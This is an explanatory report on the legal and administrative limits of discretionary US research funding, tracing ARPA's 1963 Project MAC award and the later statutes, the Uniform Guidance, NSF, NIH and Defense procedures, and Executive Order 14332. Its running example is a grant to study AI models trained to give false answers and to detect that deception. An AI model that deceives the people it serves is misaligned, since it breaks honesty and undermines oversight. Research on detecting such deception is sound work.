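# Legal and administrative limits on discretionary government research funding

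## What could a 1960s ARPA official do, and which laws allowed it?

Governments pay for much of the world's basic research. Research funding is discretionary when an agency chooses the recipients, rather than a statute dividing the money by formula. Procurement law, grant regulations, appropriations acts, audit rules and, in Europe, state aid law limit that choice. The limits differ between the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union, and some legislatures have exempted particular agencies from part of them.

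The usual point of comparison is the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist absorbed in computers. He picked people he thought bright, agreed sums with them and saw work begin within months. Britain later modelled its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on ARPA, and governments that now want to fund AI safety research have reason to ask whether they could lawfully work the same way. The answer depends partly on how much of Licklider's freedom came from law, because a legislature can restore a repealed exemption more easily than it can recreate a tiny office with a generous budget and friends in every agency it dealt with.

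### The terms

In US law, a *procurement contract* is an agreement by which the government buys goods, services or research for its own use. A *grant* is money to support a public purpose rather than to buy something for the government. A *cooperative agreement* is like a grant, except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. For example, the Navy would use a contract to pay a university to design a sonar display that the Navy will install. A grant would suit research on hearing at the same university that the Navy supports for the public's benefit. If Navy scientists will help run that research, the Navy should use a cooperative agreement. Licklider worked without these categories, which Congress wrote into statute only in the late 1970s.

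*Discretion* here means an official's legal freedom to choose what and whom to fund on his or her own judgement. In American grant law, "discretionary award" means only that the agency selects the recipient. The selection may still go through reviewers, lawyers and several layers of management, and no single official necessarily makes the final decision.

The freedom a funding route allows depends on the answers to four questions. Who may decide on the award? Must the agency hold an open call, or may it go straight to a laboratory it has in mind? What conditions attach to the money, such as progress reports, spending restrictions or a government right to cancel? Who may review or undo the award afterwards, whether a losing competitor, an auditor, a court or a minister? A route can allow freedom on one of these points and still be restrictive overall. For example, an official may be free to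 choose any recipient, but a losing competitor may be able to challenge that choice for months.

### From a train ride to a contract

The award that launched Licklider's programme went to Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It grew out of a June 1961 assignment from the Pentagon's research chief, who made ARPA responsible for improving command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and issue orders. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, notes that the study ARPA then commissioned did not mention time-sharing, the technique by which one computer serves many users at once. Licklider supplied that idea because he thought it absurd to run a battle from machines that processed jobs in batches, and ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was willing to let him try something else. IPTO therefore had a military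 purpose broad enough to cover almost anything Licklider wanted to do with computers.

Licklider started work in October 1962. In November he took a train from a conference at Hot Springs, Virginia, to Washington with Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, and suggested that Fano bring MIT's scattered computing researchers into one project. According to *Project MAC* (Van Vleck, 2025), Licklider had in mind $2 million for 1963 and $3 million for the following year, if Fano could work out how to spend it. Fano wrote the proposal between Thanksgiving and New Year, drawing on a report that an MIT study group had finished in 1961. MIT's administration approved it quickly and sent it to ARPA on 1 January 1963. The funds were authorised on 1 March. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's research-funding arm, awarded MIT $2,220,000 on ARPA's behalf, well over $20 million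 at today's prices, and the project officially opened on 1 July.

Project MAC got its money a little over three months after the conversation, and the government took two of those months. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider said he believed he had once taken an award from concept to contract in two weeks, and he mentioned a Pentagon purchasing office that handled urgent business. He was recalling events from about 25 years earlier and did not name the award, so the Project MAC dates are a better guide to how long a large award took.

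Licklider could not sign the agreement. He worked out its substance with Fano and argued for it inside ARPA, but the director, Jack Ruina, controlled the funds. "Money was running through me and therefore I had real control of projects," Ruina recalled in DARPA's *Dr. Jack Ruina* (2007). ARPA then issued an "ARPA order", which passed the funds and the task to an agent, usually a research office in one of the armed services. The agent negotiated and signed the contract, supplied a monitor and pressed the university for progress reports. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that without this arrangement it would have been foolish to attempt the programme with the staff he had.

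ARPA funded Project MAC through a contract, its ordinary instrument in these years. MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964) uses the word "contract", though later writers sometimes call the money a grant. The contract's terms were about as loose as those of a grant. Licklider wanted the programme to include time-sharing, artificial intelligence and interactive graphics, and he wanted assurance that good people would work on it. He did not prescribe which research groups should take part, and MIT had wide latitude over the individual projects. He also asked for a summer study, which brought 57 visiting researchers to MIT for six weeks in July and August 1963. Fano, quoted by Van Vleck, said that the study produced no report and that nobody had expected a formal one.

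An office head chose the recipient and his director approved the award, without a public call for proposals. The conditions mostly concerned research themes and people, and they required progress reports, which a Navy monitor collected. The government could stop paying, but a rival university had no practical way to contest the choice.

### What the law allowed

The Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947, which President Truman signed in February 1948, was the legal basis for choosing MIT without a competition. Its general rule was formal advertising, in which a military buyer published a specification, collected sealed bids and gave the contract to the responsible bidder with the most advantageous offer, usually the lowest price. This procedure works for standard goods such as blankets but works badly for research, because nobody can write an exact specification for a discovery, and the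 lowest bidder may have bid low because he did not understand the problem.

Congress listed seventeen situations in which the armed services could negotiate a contract instead of advertising it. Two of them fitted a university laboratory. One covered any service by a university, college or other educational institution, and the other covered experimental, developmental or research work by anyone. Unlike the university exception, the research exception required a written finding from a senior official and twice-yearly reports to Congress listing the contracts made under it, with the contractors' names and the amounts. Either exception could have supported the Project MAC contract with MIT, but the university exception was easier to use.

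Negotiated contracts were not entirely exempt from competition. An amendment that took effect in December 1962, while Fano was drafting his proposal, required the services to seek negotiated offers from as many qualified sources as the nature of the work allowed. But if a buyer could say that the research depended on a particular group with particular ideas, there might be only one qualified source.

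ARPA's authority came from the Department of Defense Reorganization Act of August 1958, which empowered the Secretary of Defense to carry out basic and applied research, either by contract with universities and companies or through the military departments. The Secretary gave ARPA's director a share of that power. The agent system followed from this authority, and it let ARPA use Navy contracting officers who already knew universities instead of building a contracting staff of its own.

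In September 1958 Congress allowed any federal agency that could already contract for basic research at universities and non-profit research organisations to support that research, but no other kind, by grant. Until then an agency generally needed a specific statute to make research grants, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation had. The new act also allowed agencies to let recipients keep equipment bought with the money, which would otherwise have belonged to the government. Project MAC partly involved building a working computer system, which might not have counted as basic research, and an ARPA official had little reason to test the question when contracts were available and familiar.

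The law also allowed multi-year contracts, which mattered to Licklider because he wanted commitments that would outlast his short stay in Washington. A 1952 statute let the military departments sign research contracts for up to five years. Fano remembered the Project MAC contract as renewable three years ahead. Other agencies did not have this freedom. Robert Sproull, who succeeded Ruina as ARPA's director, told DARPA (the agency's name since 1972) that the Atomic Energy Commission had designed a programme of university materials laboratories. He said the programme moved to the Pentagon because the Pentagon had authority to subsidise buildings, while the Commission could not write contracts for longer than a year. He also said the laboratory contracts were "competed and let" in 1959 and 1960, so ARPA held competitions in its early years as well as hand-picking recipients.

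### What custom and money allowed

Much of what people admire in the early IPTO did not come from statute. Nothing in the 1947 Act made ONR quick or friendly. Licklider already knew the staff at ONR and at the Air Force's research office, who had thin budgets and were glad to spend ARPA's money. He said of his contact at ONR that once they had shaken hands on something, there was no question about it. Later, Lawrence Roberts, a computer scientist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, informally monitored ARPA's contract with his own laboratory. He took on the role "on no formal terms", as he put it in a recollection that History of Computer Communications reproduces.

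Supervision was light for similar reasons. Ruina, the director, was occupied with missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, and Licklider described his attitude to computing as "benign neglect". The pattern continued under the next director. In the interview *Charles Herzfeld*, Herzfeld, a physicist who helped to run the agency in those years, explains that he and the director divided the programmes between them, and that he got IPTO because the director knew little about computing and did not want to learn. These officials kept their legal powers, but they were busy and trusted the people below them.

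Licklider inherited about $14 million and a single contract, with the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California, which he remembered as worth seven or nine million. That left him five to seven million for everything new, and Project MAC alone would take a third of it or more. He expected the computing money to pay for about ten laboratories. He thought a movement would take more, but he could settle for ten, and he thought a computing group needed at least $300,000 to do anything. These were large sums for a field in which most American funders were spending little. They also made selection easier, because an official who can fund most of the groups he respects has fewer rejected applicants to answer to than one who must turn away nine in ten.

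Licklider found his laboratories by reputation and acquaintance. Aspray suggested to him that Wayne State, Michigan and Georgia Tech had substantial computing centres but that ARPA's money seemed to have gone elsewhere. Licklider replied that he had probably spent behavioural science money at Michigan, and that most computing centres, where users handed in decks of cards and waited for a printout, held little promise for the research he wanted. This was a respectable scientific reason, but nobody outside his circle had a chance to contest it. Strangers did come to his office, so many that he had his military deputy listen to them, and he estimated that one in thirty or forty had something worth funding.

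The informal method had drawbacks that success stories tend to leave out. Licklider inherited an SDC contract that he thought was poorly directed, and he suspected that someone from the company had arranged it while spending a year in the Secretary of Defense's office. If he was right, the contract he wanted to cut came from the same freedom that produced Project MAC. Kita describes another case, involving Douglas Engelbart, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute would become famous for the computer mouse. Engelbart had proposed to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider funded him quickly, by early 1963, but overrode his plan without a reviewer's involvement, asking him to connect a display to SDC's time-sharing machine in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart recalled the first year as very unproductive.

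### The limits of 1963

Licklider's discretion still had limits. On his first day in the job, officials from the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that later became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), arrived to review a programme he had not yet begun. They liked what he told them and left his funding intact. Appropriations also limited what he could spend. Fano said that Project MAC got less than its planned $3 million in the first year because ARPA had run out of money. Licklider reported to Ruina, who reported to the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, first Herbert York and then Harold Brown. Ruina told DARPA that the programmes were so varied that it would have been a mistake for him to make final technical decisions entirely on his own, and that he relied on consultation.

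The norm that government officials should respond to proposals rather than write them affected Licklider's paperwork but did not stop him from shaping the research. A colleague warned him early on that he could not simply write proposals for people, saying, "You're a government employee now; you've got to respond to suggestions." To get round this, he toured universities asking whether anyone would like a surplus computer from the Air Force's air defence system and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations led to proposals from the universities. He admitted to Aspray and Norberg that in other cases he had practically written the proposal himself, because a gifted researcher could not see why the Pentagon wanted milestones.

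Conflict of interest was a stricter limit. Licklider came to ARPA on leave from Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts consulting firm, and he "studiously avoided" funding it. When one of the founders complained, Licklider sent him to the director's office. A criminal statute that took effect in January 1963 forbade federal officials to take part in decisions that affected their own financial interests, or those of an organisation with which they were negotiating for a job. The statute did not cover friendship. Licklider gave a contract to a small firm owned by Edward Fredkin, a former BBN colleague, so that Fredkin could bring Cambridge's ideas about computing to SDC. Licklider had also taught at MIT, and he directed Project MAC there from 1967. These ties show how small the circle was in which one person's judgement of people served as the selection procedure. None of this suggests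 corruption, and the contemporaries who knew the work thought his choices were excellent.

Within the Pentagon, goodwill sometimes protected research funding in place of formal safeguards. One official who wanted Licklider's money for other purposes arranged for a younger man to write a letter disparaging the programme. The younger man came to Licklider, disliked the task, and the two agreed to forget it.

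Congress was already scrutinising federal research funding by 1963. From 1959 a House subcommittee under L. H. Fountain of North Carolina examined how NIH managed its grants, and in reports of 1961 and 1962 it criticised the agency for weak control over how universities used the money. NIH then tightened its rules. In September 1963, two months after Project MAC opened, the House created a select committee under Carl Elliott of Alabama to study federal research spending as a whole. These inquiries did not touch Licklider's awards. His programme was small, new, inside the Defense Department and funded through contracts, while the committees looked first at the much larger grant programmes in medicine.

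### What Congress added between 1969 and 1984

The first later statute that directly affected ARPA's research limited its subject matter. In November 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew and critics in Congress worried about the Pentagon's role in universities, Congress passed an amendment associated with Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the majority leader. Section 203 of that year's military authorisation act barred the Defense Department from using the authorised funds for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, especially the National Science Foundation, to support more of the country's basic research.

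The amendment restricted the freedom that had made Licklider's programme possible. He had said he felt little pressure to make a military case for anything, and that he argued from general needs shared by soldiers, businessmen and scientists. DARPA's *Project MAC* does place the project within command and control research, and the connection was real, but it would have been hard to call it direct and apparent for every group at MIT that used the machine. The strict wording lasted one year. For fiscal 1971, Congress required only a *potential* relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, which returned most of the judgement to the department.

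The softer test did not restore the older funding practices. In August 1975 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who was by then at Stanford, learned that ARPA headquarters would not spend the amount he had requested for formal reasoning, because it saw little connection between work on mathematical proofs and tangible defence problems. Licklider was serving a second term at IPTO at the time. The proposal also exceeded the available budget, so the refusal does not clearly show the amendment's effect. Still, officials had learned to ask for a military reason, and they could do so even if the statute did not require it.

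Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it thought the executive branch had too many outside committees and that some of them let private interests influence government out of public view. The act required any committee that an agency set up or used for collective advice to have a charter, a balanced membership and a federal officer in attendance. The agency had to announce meetings in advance and generally open them to the public. Meetings can be closed on certain grounds, and panels that assess research proposals commonly rely on them.

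Licklider had no official advisers. He relied on constant talk among his contractors, and recalled telling them that the programme's future would come largely from their suggestions. Much of this remained lawful without formality after the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which left the power to decide with officials but added requirements for advice from groups. An official may still telephone ten scientists for their individual opinions or attend a conference where researchers describe their results. If the official forms the ten into a group and asks it to recommend where the budget should go, the Act applies. It does not apply to a committee made up wholly of government employees, so an agency in a hurry has a reason to keep its reviews in-house.

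In 1972 a national Commission on Government Procurement reported that agencies used contracts and grants with no consistent principle, so the same research might come with purchasing rules from one office and without them from another. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, which became law in February 1978, made the choice depend on purpose. An agency must use a procurement contract if its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant or cooperative agreement if its main purpose is to support or stimulate a public purpose authorised by law, and the choice between those two depends on how involved the agency expects to be. Congress also repealed the 1958 grants act, which the new law replaced.

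Project MAC would have been an awkward case. The Defense Department wanted better command and control, and that points towards a purchase. MIT decided most of the research, kept it open and trained students with it, which looks much more like support for science. And Licklider meant to be involved: he wanted MIT's people to visit SDC, and researchers to take time away from their own work to plan the field with him. On those facts a modern agency could defend a cooperative agreement. It would have to make up its mind, though, and the choice has consequences, because Congress stated different aims for competition in the two families. It wanted agencies to maximise competition for procurement contracts and merely to encourage it for grants and cooperative agreements. (An agency that wants to escape all three categories needs a separate statutory power to make what US law calls an other transaction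 agreement.)

The last of these statutes, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, removed the exceptions on which the 1963 method had relied. By the early 1980s the Pentagon negotiated most of its spending under the 1947 list of exceptions, and stories about absurdly priced spare parts had given Congress a popular reason to act. The Act stopped treating negotiation as an exception to advertised buying and made it an ordinary method, provided that it was competitive. The new standard was "full and open competition", meaning that every responsible source may submit an offer. A buyer who wanted to deal with only one source now had to meet one of seven narrower exceptions and, in most cases, justify the choice in writing and get approval from officials whose rank rose with the value of the contract. Neither poor planning nor the approaching expiry of funds was an acceptable justification.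 The Act also wrote into statute the existing power of Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, to hear protests from disappointed competitors, and it allowed a timely protest to hold up the award.

The 1984 Act removed the general exception for universities but made two allowances for research. An agency satisfies the competition requirement for basic research if it publishes a general call and selects among the proposals by peer or scientific review. It may also accept an unsolicited research proposal without competition if the proposal offers a unique and innovative concept that the government could not get elsewhere. Fano's proposal might have passed for innovative, but it would have been harder to call unsolicited, because Licklider had raised the idea on the train, named the sums and told Fano which themes he wanted to see. After 1984, a contracting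 officer would probably have asked ARPA to publish a call, which other universities would have had the right to answer. The officer could not have objected on this ground to a grant or a cooperative agreement, because the Act covers only procurement.

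## What must a US agency do before it can fund a research project?

Suppose a team at an American university wants $300,000 over two years to study how to detect deception in AI models. The researchers would train small language models to answer some questions falsely, then try to identify the false answers by measuring the models' internal activity. An official at a federal agency has read the team's earlier papers, likes the idea and would fund it this month if the law allowed.

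The official must first choose a legal instrument, and the purpose test in the 1977 Act mostly determines which one. The official would use a grant for a study meant to add to public knowledge, and a procurement contract for a working detector for checking AI products before the agency buys them. The same experiments could serve either purpose, so the official has some discretion in how to frame the project.

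### Authority, money and the Uniform Guidance

Before an agency can fund a research project, Congress must have passed one statute authorising the agency to support that kind of research and another appropriating the money. No agency head can waive either requirement. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money before Congress has provided it. For a project on trustworthy AI, the National Science Foundation (NSF) could most easily show that it has authority. Its founding act of 1950 lets it support basic research by grant, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to support research that contributes to trustworthy AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could fund the project only if it addressed a health question, such as whether a medical chatbot misleads patients.

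Most of the procedure comes from the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for grants and cooperative agreements. OMB first issued it in 2013 to replace at least eight overlapping sets of guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A grant programme's own statute overrides the Uniform Guidance, as the Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains, and the Uniform Guidance overrides the terms of an individual grant.

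OMB's Guidance does not apply to an agency's recipients until that agency has put it into its own regulations, as The National Law Review noted of the 2024 revision. At least 35 departments and agencies have done so. They had some room to depart from the Guidance, since OMB directed agencies in 2013 to consider whether they needed exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation*. NSF applied terms based on the 2024 revision to awards made from 1 October 2024. NSF tells universities that the government-wide rules prevail if its own guide for applicants conflicts with them.

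In May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed making the text a binding regulation and changing much of its content from 1 October. Congress blocked these changes in a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September, as Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* reports. The block lasts through 11 December 2026 and, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026), also covers any substantially similar rule. The 2024 text therefore still governs the deception project.

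### From announcement to signature

Under the Uniform Guidance, an agency that runs a competition for a grant must publish a notice of funding opportunity, which explains who may apply and how the agency will judge applications. The notice should normally stay open for at least 60 days, and for no fewer than 30 unless the agency finds an urgent reason. No general statute requires a competition for every grant, and the Guidance recognises that an agency may sometimes choose a recipient without one. Agencies hold open calls for research grants mostly because of a programme's statute, their own policy or long habit.

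The notice also need not delay a good idea. *Chapter I* of NSF's guide for applicants describes how the agency uses standing programme descriptions, which are broad statements of interest posted on its website to encourage proposals in a field. The deception team would probably find a suitable one already posted, and the official could point them to it without drafting a new call.

The Guidance then requires merit review for discretionary awards, unless a statute prohibits it. The agency must assess applications against written standards, but the government-wide rule does not require it to use outside reviewers or to fund applications in order of score. Agency statutes and policies address those points, and they differ widely.

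If the reviewers like the project, the agency must check whether the university can be trusted with the money. Statutes require it to consult federal databases that list, for example, organisations barred from government awards. The Guidance also calls for a broader risk assessment, covering matters such as financial stability, management systems, past performance and audit findings. If the findings worry the agency, it can still make the award with special conditions, such as paying only after the university submits its bills.

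NSF checks an applicant's finances and administration after its scientific staff have recommended an award. A large university would normally pass. An organisation with no active NSF award in the past five years may need further review, according to the 2023 edition of NSF's *Chapter III*, so a new non-profit could wait longer for the same project. If NSF declines a proposal on financial or administrative grounds, the applicant has 30 days to ask a division director to review the decision. The director's decision is final, and NSF offers no formal hearing because its awards are discretionary.

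The blocked OMB proposal would widen the check considerably by adding factors such as a history of discredited or non-replicable studies, certain institutional affiliations and compliance with the law on disclosing foreign gifts, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Agencies could also add special conditions during a project, within 15 days of deciding that a listed risk justified them. For now, an official who wanted to apply the new factors would need some other legal basis.

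The team's budget must follow the Guidance's cost rules. Each cost has to be reasonable, necessary for the project and properly chargeable to it. The budget includes indirect costs, which are the university's charge for buildings, administration and other shared services. If the university had negotiated an indirect rate of 50 per cent and the rate applied to every direct cost, a $300,000 budget would cover $200,000 of salaries, computing and other direct costs. An NSF programme officer, the staff scientist who handles the proposal, may suggest a smaller budget but may not bargain over the indirect rate. NSF also sets its own limit on senior researchers' pay, which generally allows each of them to draw no more than two months' salary a year from all NSF grants.

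The award terms under the Guidance require the university to report progress at least once a year and to get the agency's approval before replacing the lead researcher or changing the project's scope. The agency may end the grant in some circumstances. Statutes on particular subjects add other conditions. For example, a 2022 act bars NSF from funding a university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-sponsored language and culture centre, unless NSF's director grants a waiver.

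Executive orders have added conditions that apply beyond the funded project. A January 2025 order told agencies to make grantees certify that they do not engage in prohibited diversity practices. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026) warns that some of the new certifications require a university to assess the whole institution. If a certification is false, the university can face a fraud claim, so its lawyers may have to examine admissions and hiring before it accepts $300,000 for a computer science project.

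NSF's data policy is more likely to affect the research itself. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) requires the team to share all data supporting its publications when it publishes them. If the researchers thought some of their data would help others build deceptive models, the plan they submit with the proposal would have to include a justification for withholding it.

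At NSF, the programme officer recommends the award and a division director normally approves it, but only a grants and agreements officer can commit the government's money. A university that hires staff because of an encouraging conversation does so at its own risk. Political appointees may also have a say before the award goes out. Not counting them, about as many people are involved as in 1963, when Licklider chose MIT, Ruina released the funds and the Office of Naval Research signed the contract. The larger change since then is that, before making an award, the agency normally announces the programme publicly and obtains a written assessment from someone other than the official who wants to fund the project.

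### Reviewers at NIH, NSF and the Defense Department

At NIH, peer review is a legal condition of funding. The present requirement dates from 1985. The U.S. Code's *Peer review requirements* require NIH, as far as practical, to review applications consistently with the system in use on 20 November of that year. In 1993 Congress barred NIH from funding a proposal subject to peer review unless a majority of the reviewing group recommends it. Since 2007 a majority of the voting members of the relevant advisory council must also recommend it.

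Therefore, neither an NIH official nor the Secretary of Health and Human Services can fund the deception project over the reviewers' objection. The statute also covers research contracts, so switching to one would not help. NIH's regulations limit federal employees to a quarter of a review group, so the official could not fill the group with colleagues.

Even after a favourable vote, the Secretary may decline to fund a project because others have higher priority. But the 1993 law makes it hard to refuse a recommended project on ethical grounds. The Secretary must first convene a board of 14 to 20 people from outside the government, including at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian. If the board advises against withholding the money, the Secretary can overrule it only by finding its advice arbitrary and capricious.

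NSF has more freedom to choose reviewers, because their selection and number are set by policy rather than statute. According to NSF's 2023 chapter on review, a programme officer reviewed each proposal, usually with three to ten experts from outside the agency. A 2017 act requires NSF to keep two criteria for judging proposals: intellectual merit (advancing knowledge) and broader impacts (benefiting society).

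NSF lowered its minimum number of reviewers in December 2025 without any action by Congress. A memo to staff on 1 December cut the usual requirement from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, and in some cases only one of the two must come from outside NSF (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). The public notice followed a week later. Its explanation says that NSF staff may supply one of the two reviews, but the sentence it adds to the guide could be read as letting them supply both. The memo, reproduced by the University of Utah, refers to demands on staff and outside reviewers and to the goal of awarding the 2026 budget faster. It also says that external review remains a hallmark of the agency's process.

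The same changes made review panels optional and limited the panel summaries sent to unsuccessful applicants to three to five sentences, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* by COSSA, an association of social science societies. COSSA pointed out that the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, had just recommended more detailed reviews. In its report *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), the board asks NSF to build an agency-wide portfolio of awards so that it can respond faster to national priorities. This could help a project on AI deception if NSF made the subject a priority, though it would move some judgement from programme officers to senior management.

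The statute governing Defense Department research grants to colleges and universities requires competitive procedures rather than peer review. Under the statute, a later law overrides this requirement only if it refers to the requirement and names the institution. This guards against earmarks, in which legislators direct money to a favoured university. The department's regulations define a competitive procedure fairly loosely, as one with a notice, at least two eligible potential applicants and an impartial review of the proposals' technical merit and potential relationship to defence missions.

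The Defence Department may publish the notice or send it to as few as two eligible applicants. An official could therefore invite only the deception team and one rival laboratory to apply, but could not fund the team without a competition. The reviewers may all be government scientists, which gives officials more freedom in choosing them than NIH allows. However, the department must always hold a competition for a university research grant, and NSF does not always require one.

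### The contract route

If the agency wants the detector for its own use, the Competition in Contracting Act applies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the executive branch's rules for buying goods and services, sets the detailed procedure. A White House budget official said on 9 November 2026 that a rewrite of the FAR was "in the middle of being completed" (MeriTalk, *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*, 2026). The rewrite may simplify the procedure, but it cannot remove requirements that Congress has set by statute.

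Under full and open competition, the agency publishes a description of what it wants and the factors by which it will choose. A $300,000 contract is just small enough to avoid this procedure, because since October 2025 agencies have been able to use simplified procedures for most purchases up to $350,000. The law requires competition for those purchases only to the maximum extent practicable, so a contracting officer may approach a single source if only one is reasonably available. If the team asked for $400,000, the officer would have to hold a full competition or show that the contract qualifies for one of the Act's seven exceptions.

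One of the exceptions allows an agency to establish or maintain an essential research capability at a university or other non-profit institution. It is loosely related to the general university exception that Licklider's colleagues could use. A single two-year study would rarely qualify, so the official would look for a form of competition better suited to research.

Agencies usually invite research proposals through a *broad agency announcement*, a general call for proposals on subjects that interest them. The FAR allows it for basic and applied research, but not for developing a specific system, and only if the agency can expect proposals with different scientific approaches. According to the 2023 edition of NSF's *Chapter I*, an agency may respond to a proposal with a grant, a cooperative agreement or a contract. The agency can therefore invite proposals before choosing among them.

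The announcement describes the agency's interests and selection criteria and can stay open for many months. Scientists assess each proposal against the criteria but do not have to compare proposals with one another, because applicants are not all offering to do the same job. The agency then chooses mainly on technical quality, importance to its programmes and the funds available. This general call satisfies the 1984 Act for basic research, and Congress has since extended the provision for defence agencies to science and technology more generally. An official could publish an announcement on the reliability of AI systems, tell the deception team about it and fund them on the merits of their proposal. Other laboratories could apply too, but the official would not have to show that the team's proposal ranked above each of theirs on a common scale.

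The team could instead submit an unsolicited proposal under the 1984 Act's other allowance for research. The concept must be unique and innovative, and it must not resemble a pending competition. The FAR also requires the proposer to have developed the idea independently, without the government's supervision or direction. Officials may explain the agency's general needs beforehand, but they should not design the project. A favourable review alone does not justify an award without competition, because the officer must also be able to show that the concept is unique.

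An unfashionable idea can meet these conditions more easily than a popular one. Once an agency has published a call for proposals on detecting AI deception, it will normally send proposals on the subject to that competition. If several laboratories are known to be measuring models' internal activity for signs of false answers, the team would need to show that its method, not just its skill, was unavailable elsewhere.

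A losing competitor for a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which must by law decide within 100 days. The protester must have a direct economic interest in the contract, so a scientist who merely disapproves of the choice cannot protest. A protest filed promptly, usually within ten days of the award, stops work on the contract while GAO considers it, unless the agency finds in writing that urgent circumstances or the government's best interests require the work to go ahead. If GAO upholds the protest, it recommends a remedy, and agencies usually comply. A competitor can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can order the agency to stop.

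Funding decisions under broad agency announcements are harder to challenge than those in ordinary competitions. GAO has generally accepted that agencies have wide discretion over which research to fund under these announcements, and it reviews whether the agency broke the law, departed from its own announcement or acted in bad faith. Disappointed grant applicants have even less recourse. GAO does not normally hear their complaints unless they claim that the agency used a grant to avoid purchasing rules. They can sue the agency in an ordinary federal court for acting arbitrarily, but filing suit does not suspend the award.

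### What staff can still decide for themselves

NSF programme officers decide which proposals to recommend, with advice from reviewers. An officer can recommend the deception project over a proposal with better scores, for instance because NSF already funds three projects like the better-scoring one. The division director must agree, and unsuccessful applicants receive their reviews and an explanation. NSF policy gives officers this discretion, and no statute makes the reviewers' judgment binding. NIH officials can also depart from the order of scores, but only among proposals that have won the required majorities.

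NSF staff have the most freedom over a few types of small award that need no outside review. RAPID grants support urgent research, EAGER grants support early work on untested ideas that might transform a field, and RAISE grants support bold projects that cross disciplines. NSF's *Chapter II* sets out their conditions, and the December 2025 notice raised the funding ceilings for RAPID and EAGER by $100,000 each. All three ceilings include indirect costs.

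| | RAPID | EAGER | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | $300,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Maximum length | One year | Two years | Five years |
| What the team must show | Severe urgency about access to data, facilities or equipment | An exploratory, potentially transformative idea that does not fit existing programmes | A potentially transformative project that needs substantial funding from more than one programme or discipline and that ordinary review might miss |
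| Further funding | A renewal proposal with full outside review | A renewal proposal with full outside review | No renewal |

EAGER suits the deception project best. The team first sends an outline to a programme officer, who tells them by email whether they may submit a proposal. The project description can be up to eight pages long and must explain why the work does not belong in an ordinary programme. NSF staff review the proposal, and the officer may consult outsiders but must tell the team. If the officer declines the proposal, the team cannot ask NSF to reconsider. A proposal that passes review still needs the division's approval and a grants officer's signature, and the financial checks and award terms apply in full.

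RAPID would fit only if the researchers could show that they were about to lose something, such as the chance to record the behaviour of a model that a company was going to withdraw. The work would have to fit into one year, and overlooking an ordinary deadline would not count as urgency. Before December 2025, the request would have been too large for RAPID and exactly at the limit for EAGER.

RAISE offers more money, but at least two programme officers must support the idea before the team can apply. A project that combined computer science with the psychology of lying might qualify, though one solely within machine learning probably would not.

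NSF uses "Dear Colleague Letters" to invite RAPID, EAGER or RAISE proposals on a named topic, so the officer does not have to wait for an outline to arrive. These letters are a more public version of Licklider's tour of the universities. The December memo also exempts conference and workshop proposals of up to $200,000 from outside review, so an officer could bring researchers together to plan work on AI deception, much as Licklider's 1963 summer study did for time-sharing.

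These awards come closest to his way of working, since one official can start from their own opinion of a research group and its idea, without competing bids or outside reviewers. But they are much smaller. At today's prices, Project MAC's initial award would pay for more than fifty EAGER grants of the maximum size. An EAGER grant can also be renewed only through full outside review, so an officer cannot sustain a line of research on personal judgement alone.

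If the team already had a federal grant on a related subject, a supplement might be simpler than a new award. NSF programme officers can recommend small supplements without outside review, while larger ones may need it. NIH staff can likewise approve a supplement for work within the scope that reviewers have already endorsed, but expanding that scope requires further peer review. Because the purpose of the original grant limits what a supplement can pay for, a team funded to measure whether language models give accurate answers could plausibly ask for money to test whether some of the errors were deliberate, but a team funded to build faster chips could not.

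## Can a US research grant be vetoed or cancelled for policy reasons?

An NSF programme officer can support the deception project through an EAGER grant without using outside reviewers. Since August 2025, however, an executive order has required a political appointee or the appointee's designee to review awards like this before the agency makes them. If NSF makes the award, its standard grant conditions let it end the project early if the agency's priorities change. Political appointees can therefore gain discretion over research even as the scientists who run the programmes lose some.

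### Review by a senior appointee

President Trump signed *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), Executive Order 14332, on 7 August 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot override a statute. The order told each agency head to put a senior political appointee in charge of a review process for discretionary grants. An appointee or designee must approve each funding announcement before the agency publishes it. The appointee must also check that each award is consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest before the agency makes it.

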